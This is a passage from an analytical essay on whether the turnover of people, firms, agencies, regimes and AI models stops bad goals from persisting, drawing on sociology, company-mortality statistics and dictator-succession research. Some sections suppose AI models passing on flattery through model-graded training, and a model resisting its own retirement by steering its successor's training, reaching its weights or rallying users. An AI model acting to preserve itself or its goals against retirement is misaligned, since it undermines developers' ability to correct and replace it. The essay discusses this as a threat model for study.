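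Even if Barnett is right, the changes he expects would not necessarily correct harmful behaviour. A group of AI systems that cheats its customers might drift into some other fraud. People who suffer under a human institution can sometimes push it to improve, because it needs their work or their votes. Selection among AI systems would favour whichever ones gained the most computing power and customers, and those might not treat people well. Barnett does not claim otherwise. He doubts that anyone could fully solve alignment, and he sees little reason to delay cultural change that he thinks is inevitable. Wei Dai, who argued with him in the same thread, said that he was "pretty scared" by how easily culture might reshape human values, and wanted people to solve that problem as well as AI alignment.

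Selection may also stop changing values. Hanson notes that competition in a stable environment could eventually settle on whichever values are fittest, and that these would then persist without any ruler to enforce them. MacAskill expects change to slow once one value system dominates the world and has no rivals. He compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises him for assuming that history generally runs from early flexibility to later rigidity.

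To prevent value lock-in, MacAskill proposes preserving many value systems while people think carefully about which are best, for centuries if necessary. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to hold back competition for that long could lock in its own values instead. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill still argued against locking in today's best guesses, because they may contain errors that nobody can yet see, and said that a coalition of democracies would be a safer builder of superintelligence than any single actor.

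## The case that turnover alone is a weak safeguard

Some people doubt that replacing a person or a model usually changes the goal, an assumption shared by those who fear an immortal AI ruler and those who point out how soon developers retire their models. They think a goal survives replacement whenever the people who choose and train the newcomer share the goal or fail to notice it. They add that turnover removes good goals as readily as bad ones, and that a ruler who knows when he must leave has a reason to try to stay in power. Most of the scholars behind this view wrote about trades, political parties and firms before language models existed, so applying it to AI is an analogy and needs its own evidence.

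### Arrangements that outlast their founders

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that the basic structure of a type of organisation changes little after the period in which it first appeared. In *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, reprinted in 1986, he reasons that founders can use only the social methods available to them, and that they set up organisations of a given type once those methods make it practical. His example is urban building, with its specialised craftsmen, separate subcontractors for each craft, craft unions and a contract between builder and customer. European cities developed this arrangement before the industrial revolution, when they already had dense settlement, courts that enforced contracts and wage labourers who could change employers. It has lasted through many generations of builders.

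Stinchcombe thinks the arrangement lasted partly because it suits the problems of building and partly because tradition and vested interests protect it. Only the second reason is much of a worry. An arrangement that lasts because it works should lose support when it stops working, but one that lasts because subcontractors profit from it may not. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. His example concerns structure, not goals, but a structure can pass a goal on to new staff. New salesmen who are paid more for large sales will learn to push them, whatever they thought before they joined.

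Robert Michels, a German sociologist, argues that members of a large party can change individual leaders but remain under the rule of a few. He studied the German Social Democrats, the first socialist party in the world with a million members, and belonged to the party from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book *Political Parties*, he argues that a large membership cannot meet to decide everything, so it elects delegates. The delegates learn law, public finance and parliamentary procedure, which members with other jobs have no time to learn. Soon the members keep leaders whose views they reject because they can find no adequate substitute.

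Some early unions tried to build in turnover. Many in England chose their delegates in rotation or by lot, and the Italian farm workers' leagues opened their accounts to every member, partly so that any of them could learn enough to take over. These customs died out as the work grew harder. The German party instead opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906, which gave preference to people who already held posts. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were existing officials, 49 found posts as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual work.

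Michels describes how the party absorbed newcomers. Branches often treated a member of eight or ten years' standing as young. When a Young Socialist movement appeared, the party and union leaders set up a committee to guide it and took eight of the twelve seats. In several districts the leaders nominated one another in turn as delegates to the party congress, so the delegates rotated without anyone new joining them.

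His evidence only partly supports the claim that goals outlast the people who hold them, because on his account the party's founding goal did not survive. The reference entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* describes the ruling cliques of such parties as having an interest in preserving and expanding the organisation. So some goals do pass from one set of leaders to the next, but the founders do not choose which ones.

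Michels also overstates his case by calling it a law. He mentions that young men often ran the Italian party, and he blames the Germans' obedience partly on national character, so his findings may not apply equally elsewhere. Jacobin makes the safer claim that large parties have "at least a tendency" to fall under the control of professional functionaries. Michels reports that old leaders often give way to the members' opinion when a rival group threatens to displace them. He calls this submission feigned, but these leaders still adopt the members' policy, so the threat of replacement can change a policy even if actual replacement would not.

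### Recruits who resemble the staff

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model to explain how an organisation can stay the same while its people change. People apply to places that seem to suit them, managers hire those who seem to fit, and those who do not fit leave. A firm with a reputation for hard selling would attract hard sellers, and its scrupulous staff would resign. Resignations can expose wrongdoing, as *AI-enabled coups* and other works point out, but in such a firm they also remove the people most likely to object.

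Simple arithmetic separates the effect of leaving from the effect of hiring. Suppose that everyone in a firm cheats customers, that a tenth of the staff leave each year, and that one recruit in five is willing to cheat. If recruits keep the habits they arrive with, the share of cheats after ten years is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.48

and it continues to fall towards one fifth. If managers hire only people willing to cheat, the share is still 100 per cent, although about two-thirds of the original staff have gone. The rate of leaving determines how quickly the staff come to resemble the recruits, but it has no effect on what the recruits are like. The sum also assumes that recruits learn nothing from their colleagues, which laboratory and field tests of staff replacement can check.

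Early tests of Schneider's model gave it little support. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988) measured 14 psychological needs in students close to graduation. The students watched recorded interviews with two fictional employers, one rewarding individual achievement and the other joint effort, then accepted a job offer from one. Students who chose different employers differed only in their need for achievement. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* examined people leaving an organisation and found no relationship between departures and similarity of personality.

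Better evidence came thirty years later. Most earlier studies had compared several firms at a single moment, which cannot show whether any of them is becoming more uniform. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, followed employees over time and found that staff grew more alike, mainly because of whom the firms hired. The effect was strongest for extraversion. The sample came from three South Korean companies, a manufacturer, a bank and a pharmaceutical firm, according to Fox School of Business' *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* This supports Schneider on personality, but it is little evidence about goals, because a firm full of extraverts may treat its customers well or badly.

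Other pressures make staff more varied. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, give equal-employment law in the United States as an example, and describe competing forces that push organisations towards sameness and towards diversity. They also report that executives grow more attached to the status quo the longer they serve, which is an argument for replacing them. Schneider himself, as Bretz and colleagues summarise him, thought that a uniform staff responds badly to change, so the organisation stagnates and eventually dies unless someone counteracts the process. If he is right, the process that preserves a firm's bad goal also shortens the firm's life, though the firm may still last for decades.

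### The same trait in a line of models

Selection has a close counterpart in AI. A developer can use an existing model to score a new model's answers, then train the new model towards answers that score highly. If the old model gives high scores to flattery, the new model learns to flatter, even though nobody copied any weights from the old one. The new model may then score the next model's answers.

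The attraction and attrition that Schneider describes may also occur among an AI model's users. People who enjoy flattery would stay with a flattering model and rate it highly, while people who dislike it would go elsewhere. If the developer trains the next model on the remaining users' ratings, it learns from a group that the old model helped to select. This is a conjecture, but a developer could test it by comparing the ratings of users who left with those of users who stayed.

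A lineage can therefore keep a trait that no single model in it holds for long. With retention of 80 per cent, inheritance alone would leave 11 per cent of the trait's strength after ten generations. But suppose that the ratings which first produced the trait are still in use, and add back a tenth of its original strength each time. After ten generations 55 per cent remains, and the trait levels off at 50 per cent, where the loss and the addition balance:

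0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50

A trait can also return after it has disappeared from every model in service, because a developer may train a new model on a withdrawn model's stored text years later.

Developers who notice such a trait can start again from different data, whereas nobody can erase what a party official learned from his predecessor.

### Turnover removes good goals too

Imagine a bank with 100 branches. Staff in 90 of them give honest advice, and staff in the other ten sell whatever earns the most commission. Honest advice survives a change of manager nine times in ten, because it takes patience to learn and earns less. Hard selling survives 99 times in 100, because it pays the new manager immediately. A branch that loses one habit takes up the other. After ten changes of manager in each branch, only about 34 branches still give honest advice, and the number eventually settles at about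 nine.

If a change of manager ends honest advice with chance a, and ends hard selling with chance b, the long-run share of honest branches is

b / (a + b) = 0.01 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 9 per cent

This formula does not include how often people are replaced, so a bank that changed its managers twice as often would reach the same result in half the time. Over many rounds, turnover favours whichever habit passes on most reliably, whether or not customers want it. In the party that Michels studied, officials kept an interest in the party's survival, which every new official acquired along with his salary, and lost aims that would have put the party at risk.

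Frequent turnover does shorten each bad spell. A hard-selling branch keeps its habit for 100 managers on average, which is 300 years if managers serve for three years and 100 years if they serve for one. This is a gain for anyone who mainly fears lock-in, although honest spells also become shorter. But more successions increase the risk of harm that nobody can undo. If one new ruler in a hundred would cause such harm, the risk is about 10 per cent over ten successions and about 33 per cent over forty.

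Voters, boards and developers usually choose replacements for a purpose. If they dislike hard selling, for example, they can make it much less likely to survive a change of manager. Sceptics can accept this and still hold that turnover alone is a weak safeguard, because the protection comes from the choosers' judgement, and turnover only gives them a chance to use it. It helps little against a goal that the choosers share or cannot see.

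### An end that its subject can foresee

A rule that removes someone on a fixed date also gives him a reason to break it. Let staying in office be worth K to a ruler, leaving quietly L, and trying to stay but failing F. If an attempt would succeed with chance p, he gains by trying when

pK + (1 − p)F > L

With K at 100, L at 60 and F at 0, he needs a better than 60 per cent chance of success. If he expects prosecution once he leaves, L may fall to 10, and any chance above 10 per cent is enough. A known departure date also gives him years to improve his chances by appointing loyal judges or grooming an obedient successor.

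Michels saw something similar in office-holders with no fixed term limit. A delegate elected for one purpose came to regard the post as his property, and threatened reprisals if members refused to reinstate him. Even resignation could strengthen a leader's hold. Bismarck repeatedly offered to resign to make the German emperor obey him. In May 1906, 24 of Italy's 27 socialist deputies resigned after a quarrel with party members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three. Michels wrote that when a law restrains leaders, "it is the laws which gradually weaken, and not the leaders".

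He presents this as a general truth, and presidents who evade term limits show that it sometimes holds. But a fixed date also helps a ruler's opponents. Evasion is harder to disguise because everyone can see when the date passes, and rivals who expect the ruler to leave then have less reason to revolt sooner.

The argument applies to an AI model only if the model has a goal that concerns what happens after its current run. If a shopping assistant learned in training only to close the current sale, withdrawing it next month would not interfere with its goal. The model must also have information about its retirement. Developers usually announce the date after training has ended, so the model would have to come across it in a search result, a document or a user's message. Any model that can search the web can therefore find the notice that customers use to prepare.

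Retirement must also threaten the goal. If the next model will pursue the same goal, the current one has no reason to keep itself in service, unless its goal includes its own survival. Finally, the model needs a reasonable chance that nobody will stop it and some means of acting, such as access to its weights, a part in training its successor, or users who will campaign for it.

Human rulers usually want to stay in office themselves. A model with a long-range goal might achieve it just as well by influencing how its successor is trained. Developers create that opportunity whenever they use one model to teach or grade another. Tests of whether models resist shutdown would miss this.

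### What evidence can settle

Much of the disagreement among the three camps is about checkable facts, such as how completely institutions die. If a failed firm's staff, routines and methods mostly move to its buyer, or a fallen regime's officials mostly keep their posts, then high death rates among firms and regimes give little protection against their goals. If these people and practices mostly scatter, the first camp is right to value institutional death.

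Another question is whether new people change an institution's goals, since a change of direction can itself drive people out. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found that staff turnover rose in young high-technology companies whose leaders changed how they managed employment. Someone who saw only that new staff and new methods appeared together might credit the new staff with a change that came before them.

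Researchers can also test whether rules can force change, because term limits and compulsory rotation have long records. A study should include the cases in which a ruler abolished the limit or installed a loyal successor, since counting only the limits still in force would make them look stronger than they are.

The last dispute is over how much a new model inherits from an older one. Distillation experiments can measure how much of a trait, such as a goal, passes to the new model, with and without attempts to filter it out of the training data. If little passes on, that would support the view that models end sooner than institutions do, provided that the new model's own training does not add the trait back. Retiring a model after eighteen months would do little to end its goal if the next model inherits much of it.

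## How long firms and public agencies last, and what outlives them

About half of the companies on North American stock markets disappear from the records within ten to twelve years of first appearing there. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) estimated this in *The mortality of companies* from the sales reports of 26,561 companies between 1950 and 2009. They dated a company's birth from the first year it reported sales to Compustat, a database of listed companies, and its death from the year it stopped. A brewery that first sold shares to the public after eighty years in business would therefore count as new.

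The half-life depends on how one treats the companies that were still alive in 2009. Daepp and colleagues first used only companies that had both appeared and vanished during the period, and got about seven years. This is too short because it leaves out the companies that lasted longest. A company that appeared in 1990 and was still reporting in 2009, for example, had lived for at least 19 years, though its full lifespan was unknown. When they included such companies, they found 0.058 deaths per company per year, which gives a half-life of just under twelve years. Two other methods, which allow the death rate to change with age, gave 10.5 and 10.8 years. Compustat also has suspiciously few deaths before 1975, but leaving out the early decades changed the estimates by less than two years.

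Daepp and colleagues also found that the death rate of listed companies hardly changes with age. It dips only slightly in the first few years after listing, perhaps because a company that has just sold shares has cash to keep operating. By contrast, Stinchcombe thought that young organisations die more often because they lack experience and connections, while others expected old firms to die more often because they grow rigid.

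A flat death rate is mild evidence against the idea that companies in general make themselves safer as they age, though it doesn't rule out that a minority do. Daepp and colleagues fitted curves to their data that level off before every firm has died, and they accept that more firms may survive for extremely long periods than a constant death rate predicts.

Their extrapolation understates the number of long-lived companies. They calculate that at a rate of 0.1 deaths a year, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200, although several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. The rate of 0.1 comes from the calculation that left out the surviving companies. At 0.058, about 300,000 would reach 100 and about 900 would reach 200.

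### New businesses and the biggest ones

Most businesses never sell shares to the public, and new businesses close much faster than listed ones. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 34.7 per cent of the private establishments that opened in March 2013 were still open in March 2023. A fifth had closed in the first year. Rim (2025) reports in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* that 51.6 per cent of those founded in March 2019, the most recent group to reach five years, were still operating in March 2024, about the same share as in earlier groups.

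These death rates fall steeply with age. The 2013 group lost 20 per cent in the first year and about 9 per cent a year over the next nine. Rim's rounded figures for businesses founded since 1994 show that about a third survived ten years, a fifth twenty and 13 per cent thirty, which is a loss of about 5 per cent a year in the second decade and 4 per cent in the third. Poleg, a commentator who uses the same official data, finds that young manufacturing plants closed about 3.9 times as often as those at least ten years old, though his count omits plants with 100 or more workers.

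Both patterns can hold at once, because companies that reach the stock market have usually survived the stage at which most new businesses fail. The figures for new businesses are useful to a bank deciding whether to lend to someone opening a café. The figures for listed companies are more relevant to the concern about lasting misalignment, because they help to show how long an established company keeps its place, and a small new business that cheats its customers has little power to entrench itself.

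The official figures also count establishments. QualityInfo's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* explains that an establishment is usually a single physical location, whereas a firm can own several. When a supermarket chain closes one shop, the figures record a death even though the chain is still in business.

Survival rates that count every establishment equally don't show how many people work in the old ones. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018), some 569,000 establishments opened in March 1994 with about 4.1 million staff. By March 2017 only 102,000 were left, but they had grown and employed 2.3 million people. So the surviving 18 per cent of establishments had 56 per cent as many jobs as the whole group had at the start. Across the whole private sector, 43.9 per cent of employees in March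 2018 worked in establishments at least 25 years old, according to the Bureau's *43.9 percent of private employment in business establishments* (2019). Most businesses close within a few decades, but a large share of workers, and presumably of customers, deal with those that last longer.

Another popular figure is the average time a company stays in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies. Apollo's *Average tenure of companies in the S&P 500 index keeps declining* (2026) shows it falling from 61 years in 1958 to 15 in 2026. The 2026 figure looks like a forecast, because Apollo drew its chart from older reports by Innosight, a consultancy, one of which predicted 14 years for 2026. The latest measured value seems to be just over 21 years in 2020, a seven-year average from Statista's *Average company lifespan on Standard and Poor's 500 Index*.

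IMD's *Why corporate lifespans are shrinking* (2026) mistakes time in the index for lifespan when it claims that the average S&P 500 company "now lasts under 20 years". A company leaves the index when another buys it or when it shrinks relative to its rivals, and in the second case it may keep trading for decades. The index figure shows only that companies now spend less time among the largest. That decline still matters, because a company that drops out has probably lost some of its power to do harm.

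It is much less clear that companies now die sooner. *On the Mortality of Companies* compares American businesses founded between 1947 and 1954 with groups founded since 1994, and the earlier businesses died off faster.

### Public agencies

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested the common belief that government agencies never die. He compared the agencies in the US government's executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) notes that only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15 per cent, had gone. If the rate was constant, that is a loss of about 0.3 per cent a year and a half-life of more than 200 years.

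In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) listed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives this as 62 per cent, but it is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so about 3.8 per cent ended each year, giving a half-life of about 18 years. This annual rate is about twelve times Kaufman's, although both are for agencies of the same government.

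Much of the gap comes from which agencies the studies counted. An agency that opened in 1934 and closed in 1946 existed in neither of the two years Kaufman compared, so he did not count its death. He also looked only at executive departments, which may protect their agencies better than independent bodies can protect themselves, and he admitted that his selection heavily favoured continuity.

The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme against the Depression of the 1930s, shows how much such a count can miss. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organisations that began between 1933 and 1936. More than half lasted twelve years or less, so at least 34 began and ended between Kaufman's two dates. Another 20 lasted at least fifty years, and few lasted between twelve and fifty. Sixteen still existed in 2007, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American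 financial markets.

Lewis's sample has its own bias because it starts in 1946, which leaves out the Treasury, the State Department and every other old agency that had already proved durable. He thinks that older agencies were not by nature much more durable, and that people remember the survivors and forget agencies such as the US Shipping Board. He is probably right about the agencies of the 1910s and 1920s, but a citizen in 1997 still dealt with many agencies outside his sample.

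An agency's risk of termination also depends on its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the same agencies and found that the risk rises at first, peaks about five years after an agency begins work and then falls. They explain this by arguing that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is disloyal or incompetent, and that closing one is expensive and hard to undo. On this account, an agency that hides a bad goal through its early years is less likely to be closed afterwards, which is worse for the public than the constant risk that listed companies face at any age.

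Lewis identified a change of party in power as the main reason agencies ended. An agency was about 67 per cent more likely to end in a given year if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it began. The risk more than tripled if one party had controlled both the presidency and Congress when the agency was created and the other party now controlled both. Agencies that Congress had created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order.

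Agencies therefore end largely because the politicians above them change, and this protects the public mainly against goals that one party dislikes. Party differences do not fully explain why agencies end, though, because Boin and colleagues found that Democrats, who had created the New Deal bodies, also abolished 83 per cent of those that ended. Some were emergency relief bodies, which lasted about eight years on average.

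### Mergers, failures and companies that come back

All these death rates include events that leave an organisation largely intact. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1 per cent of the company deaths that Daepp and colleagues recorded. Bankruptcy accounts for 4.5 per cent and liquidation, in which a company sells its assets and closes, for 3.5 per cent. Another 15.2 per cent left the stock market, and 28 per cent fall under "other".

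If listed companies could end only through bankruptcy or liquidation, and the yearly rate for those causes stayed the same, their half-life would be about 150 years instead of twelve. If every death under "other" was also a failure, the half-life would be about 33 years. Both estimates are rough and probably too long, since some struggling companies sell themselves to a rival to avoid bankruptcy and would fail if no one could buy them.

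Daepp and colleagues observe that companies that disappear in a merger often persist in some form inside the buyer, and think that the acquired company and the buyer may be only loosely tied at first. Investors may welcome an acquisition. Mauboussin and Callahan, in *Birth, Death, and Wealth Creation*, count being acquired at a large premium among the good reasons for a company to die.

That premium makes company deaths a less reliable way to end bad behaviour. A firm that profits by misleading its customers looks attractive to a buyer who sees only its sales. The buyer may then spread the firm's methods to a much larger business, or discover them and stop them. The merger statistics don't record which happened.

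A company's debts and wrongs can outlive it under the rules of successor liability, which determine when a new owner must answer for them. In a merger, the combined company normally takes on both companies' obligations. Someone who buys only the assets normally does not take on the seller's, which is one reason buyers like such deals. American courts generally make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the sale was in effect a merger, the new company merely continues the old one, or the parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors.

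These rules decide who pays and change behaviour only indirectly. A buyer that has to compensate the old firm's victims has more reason to find out what its new staff are doing than a buyer that is free of the claims.

Some owners deliberately close a company to shed its debts and then reopen the same business under a new one, a practice associated with the term "phoenix company". For example, a builder who owes £400,000 to suppliers and the tax office might sell his vans and tools cheaply to a second company he controls, let the first collapse, and have the same crew on site the following Monday. Business statistics would then show one death and one birth. He could repeat this every three years for his whole career. Officials have trouble counting such abuse because restarts after honest failures can look the same on paper.

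Here a high death rate is a sign that misconduct is going well, because the turnover of companies is part of the method.

Other companies survive for years without earning enough to pay the interest on their debts. Economists, among them Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann, call them zombie firms. A bank may keep lending to such a company because calling in the loan would force the bank to admit a loss. Survival data do not distinguish zombie firms from thriving ones. Bankruptcy is supposed to remove companies that serve their customers badly, but lenders can delay it for a long time. A zombie firm depends on its lenders, though, and has little power to resist if they decide to stop lending.

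Even very old firms can end in a sale of this sort. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder and reputedly the world's oldest company, dated its founding to 578. Daepp and colleagues note that it went into liquidation in 2006, when the Takamatsu Corporation bought its assets. A count of legal entities would treat this as a death after more than 1,400 years, although the firm's assets went to another company.

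### What remains of a closed agency

Closing an agency rarely ends its work. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if Congress or the president abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He notes that in the second case the staff and some of the work persist. *Organizational Demography* describes a broader approach, under which a change of name alone can count as an end. Under that approach, the Dutch air traffic service ended in 1998, when the government renamed it to mark a more international role.

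Two closures in the US Interior Department had very different effects on the agencies' staff and work. After Republicans won control of Congress, they abolished the Bureau of Mines in 1995, eliminating its staff and most of its functions. More than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months. They also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey, which the same Republicans had hoped to close. Goals held by the Biological Service's staff could therefore survive as government policy under another agency's name, while those held by the Bureau's staff had little chance of surviving.

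An agency's duties can also outlive it when it is abolished after a failure. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, after a costly crisis among the savings banks it supervised, and its duties went to two new offices and an existing deposit insurer. Carpenter and Lewis point out that programmes often continue in this way because the law still requires them. In 1996 Hazel O'Leary, then energy secretary, told Congress that most of her department's programmes would continue even if Congress abolished it. She was defending her own department, but the record of other closures mostly supports her claim.

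The closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, went much further. The State Department announced it in March 2025 (Steakin and Bruggeman, *After months of cuts, State Department says it's officially shuttering USAID*, 2025). The government fired roughly 2,000 employees, cancelled more than 80 per cent of the agency's grants and moved its functions into the State Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *State Department creates new humanitarian bureau after shuttering USAID* (2026). A year later the department set up a disaster relief bureau with just over 200 direct employees, about a third of the number who had done the equivalent work at USAID, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reorganizes Foreign Aid at Fraction of USAID's Size* (2026).

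The work of disaster relief continued, but under new control and with far fewer people. Lewis argues that moving an agency changes how much influence politicians have over it, and that a change of policy usually follows. If he is right, an agency's work can outlast the agency but serve a different goal, chosen largely by the politicians who decide where the work moves.

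## What changes when a ruler dies or a regime falls

A country can lose its ruler, its regime or the state itself, and each loss leaves different things in place. A regime is the group that controls who rules, such as a party, a royal family or a circle of officers, and the rules that group follows. The Soviet Union lost its ruler when Stalin died in March 1953, but the Communist Party held power for another 38 years. Iran lost both its ruler and its regime in 1979, when protests drove out the Shah and Muslim clerics took over, but the Iranian state survived. The Soviet state ended in December 1991, and 15 countries took its place.

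A ruler's private vendetta will probably die with him. A party's claim to govern alone can outlast a dozen leaders.

### How long regimes, constitutions and states last

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compiled data on the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, including how each lost power and whether another autocracy followed. About half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. Counting a regime as over whenever its leader falls makes autocracies look about half as durable as they are. If a regime is over only when democracy replaces it, they look twice as durable, because the Shah's monarchy in Iran, for example, would count as surviving under the clerics.

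Barbara Geddes's 1999 review put the average lifespan at about nine years for military regimes, 15 for personalist regimes, in which a single leader controls appointments and policy, and 23 for single-party regimes. She argued that officers who disagree would often rather return to barracks than split the army, whereas rival factions in a ruling party all do better by staying in office together. Single-party regimes were also well equipped to survive a leader's death, because a party can replace its leader without breaking up.

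*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, found that about half of the national constitutions written since 1789 ended within 19 years. But a new constitution does not always bring new rulers, and a constitution can outlast the regime that wrote it. Augusto Pinochet's military government gave Chile a constitution in 1980. He left the presidency in 1990, but the constitution kept unelected members in the Senate until the reforms of 2005, and voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023.

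States last much longer. In a 2023 paper in *PNAS*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues examined hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries, then levelled off. American agencies, by contrast, become safer after their first few years. The rising risk among states fits Robin Hanson's view that complex systems decay, though Scheffer and his colleagues also suggest environmental damage and growing inequality as possible causes. A state's methods can outlast it. When the Manchus replaced China's Ming dynasty in 1644, they kept the examinations that chose its officials, and these continued until 1905.

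### When a ruler dies in office

In 2016, 11 of the world's 55 dictators were at least 69 years old. In *When Dictators Die*, the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz concluded that the systems these men had built would probably survive their deaths. They examined all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, according to their summary for Good Authority, a politics site. The regime remained intact through the following year in 87 per cent of cases, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a press release about the study. Another version of their argument, on the website Madan, gives 92 per cent for 79 deaths up to 2014. So only about six to ten of the 79 regimes fell.

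When leaders left other than by natural death, the regime lasted the year in only 43 per cent of cases, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. This comparison exaggerates how calm a natural death is, because the other exits include civil wars and foreign invasions, whose organisers often want to destroy the regime as well as remove its leader. A one-year window may also miss slower endings. Francisco Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held a free election in June 1977.

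Even personalist regimes, which depend most on one man, survive the leader's death about 80 per cent of the time, a researcher told Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). The figure comes from work on leaders who had already ruled for 20 years. The researcher agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the elite have a strong incentive to change nothing. Ministers, generals and businessmen who owe their positions to the dead ruler can lose everything in a succession struggle, so they have good reason to settle on someone quickly.

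Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, made a king's death less of a threat to his regime. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) argue that a king without an heir gives his nobles little reason to stay loyal, because he cannot reward them after his death. If he appoints a powerful successor, that man has both the means and a motive to overthrow him. Primogeniture largely avoids this dilemma because a young heir can wait to inherit. Kokkonen and Sundell found that in European monarchies between 1000 and 1800, subjects and rivals deposed fewer kings where the eldest son inherited.

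A regime that survives its ruler's death may still change its policies. Islam Karimov ruled Uzbekistan for about 25 years and died in 2016. The constitution gave interim power to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite chose the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, who won an election that December. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz used this as their example of an uneventful transition. Mirziyoyev later freed some political prisoners and ended the state's systematic use of forced labour in the cotton harvest. A count of surviving regimes would include Uzbekistan but would not reflect these changes.

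### Accidental deaths as an experiment

It is hard to measure how much a ruler matters, because countries often change leaders in response to events. If a recession brings down a president and the economy then recovers, his successor may deserve no credit. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in 2005 by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (2018) calls their work the most notable exception to a general lack of systematic research on leaders' health.

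The timing of a leader's fatal heart attack has little to do with the economy, so the country changes leader at a roughly random time. Jones and Olken compared average growth in the years before and after 57 such deaths since the Second World War. They tested whether growth changed, in either direction, by more than it normally does between two such periods. If leaders were interchangeable, the change around a death would be no larger than usual.

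Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to economic growth. The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially where no party or legislature restrained the ruler, and they found no clear effect in democracies.

The method works best for sudden deaths, because a long illness can have effects before the leader dies. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* is about how supporters may desert a leader who is too ill to keep rewarding them. Growth may also suffer. In the model in *No Country for Old Men*, a dictator spreads the economy's resources over his expected reign, and growth falls as his remaining time shortens. Evidence from dictators in 116 countries supports the model. Part of any recovery after a long illness may therefore come from the end of this bad period rather than from the successor's ability.

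Jones and Olken later applied the same idea to assassinations, comparing attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed, since the outcome often depends on luck. They found that a move to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely when an autocrat was killed than when the attempt failed. That is a larger political effect than Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find for natural deaths, perhaps because a sick ruler's allies have time to prepare.

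These studies suggest that an autocrat's death often changes what the government does but seldom changes who controls it. They do not show that the change is usually an improvement, because the growth test counts a collapse the same as a boom.

### Caplan on succession

Bryan Caplan argued in a 2008 essay on totalitarianism that succession did the most to change communist ideology, and there is some historical support for this. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's terror in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. Deng Xiaoping began opening China's economy in 1978, two years after Mao died. Both men came from the ruling party, so studies of regime survival do not capture either change.

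But some successions changed little. Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982 and Yuri Andropov in 1984, and serious reform came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985. North Korean rulers died in 1994 and 2011, and each time a son took over and kept both the family's absolute power and the country's nuclear programme. *AGI and Lock-in* reports that Caplan also thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. On that account, a ruler's death gave the doubters a chance to act but did not cause their doubts. In a country sealed off from such comparisons, the next ruler might still believe in the system.

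Caplan has also guessed that Stalin, if he had never aged, would have had an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia in 2018, 65 years after his actual death. That implies a risk of losing power of about 0.3 per cent a year.

### Sandberg on rulers who do not age

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, published an interview in which Sandberg disagreed with Caplan and explained his own estimate. He had used databases of political leaders to fit a Cox proportional hazards model, which separates the effect of time in office from that of other factors. A simple version is

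h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b × age)

where h(t) is the risk of losing power after t years in office, h₀(t) is the part of that risk that depends only on time served, and b measures how much each year of age adds. Fixing the age in the fitted model gives an estimate of how long rulers would last if they did not grow old. Sandberg found that they would rule about four years longer, on top of an average of 12 years or a little more.

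Sandberg explained the small effect by describing a typical reign. A new dictator is at high risk because he has many enemies. The risk drops as he gets rid of them and later climbs slowly, partly because he is ageing. Sandberg said few dictators die at home in bed, and most are brought down by the powerful men around them, who may tire of waiting.

He called this "a little statistical model", and *AGI and Lock-in* still listed the results as forthcoming in October 2023. The estimate therefore rests on his spoken summary, in which he did not say how he chose the leaders or how he handled leaders still in power in the model.

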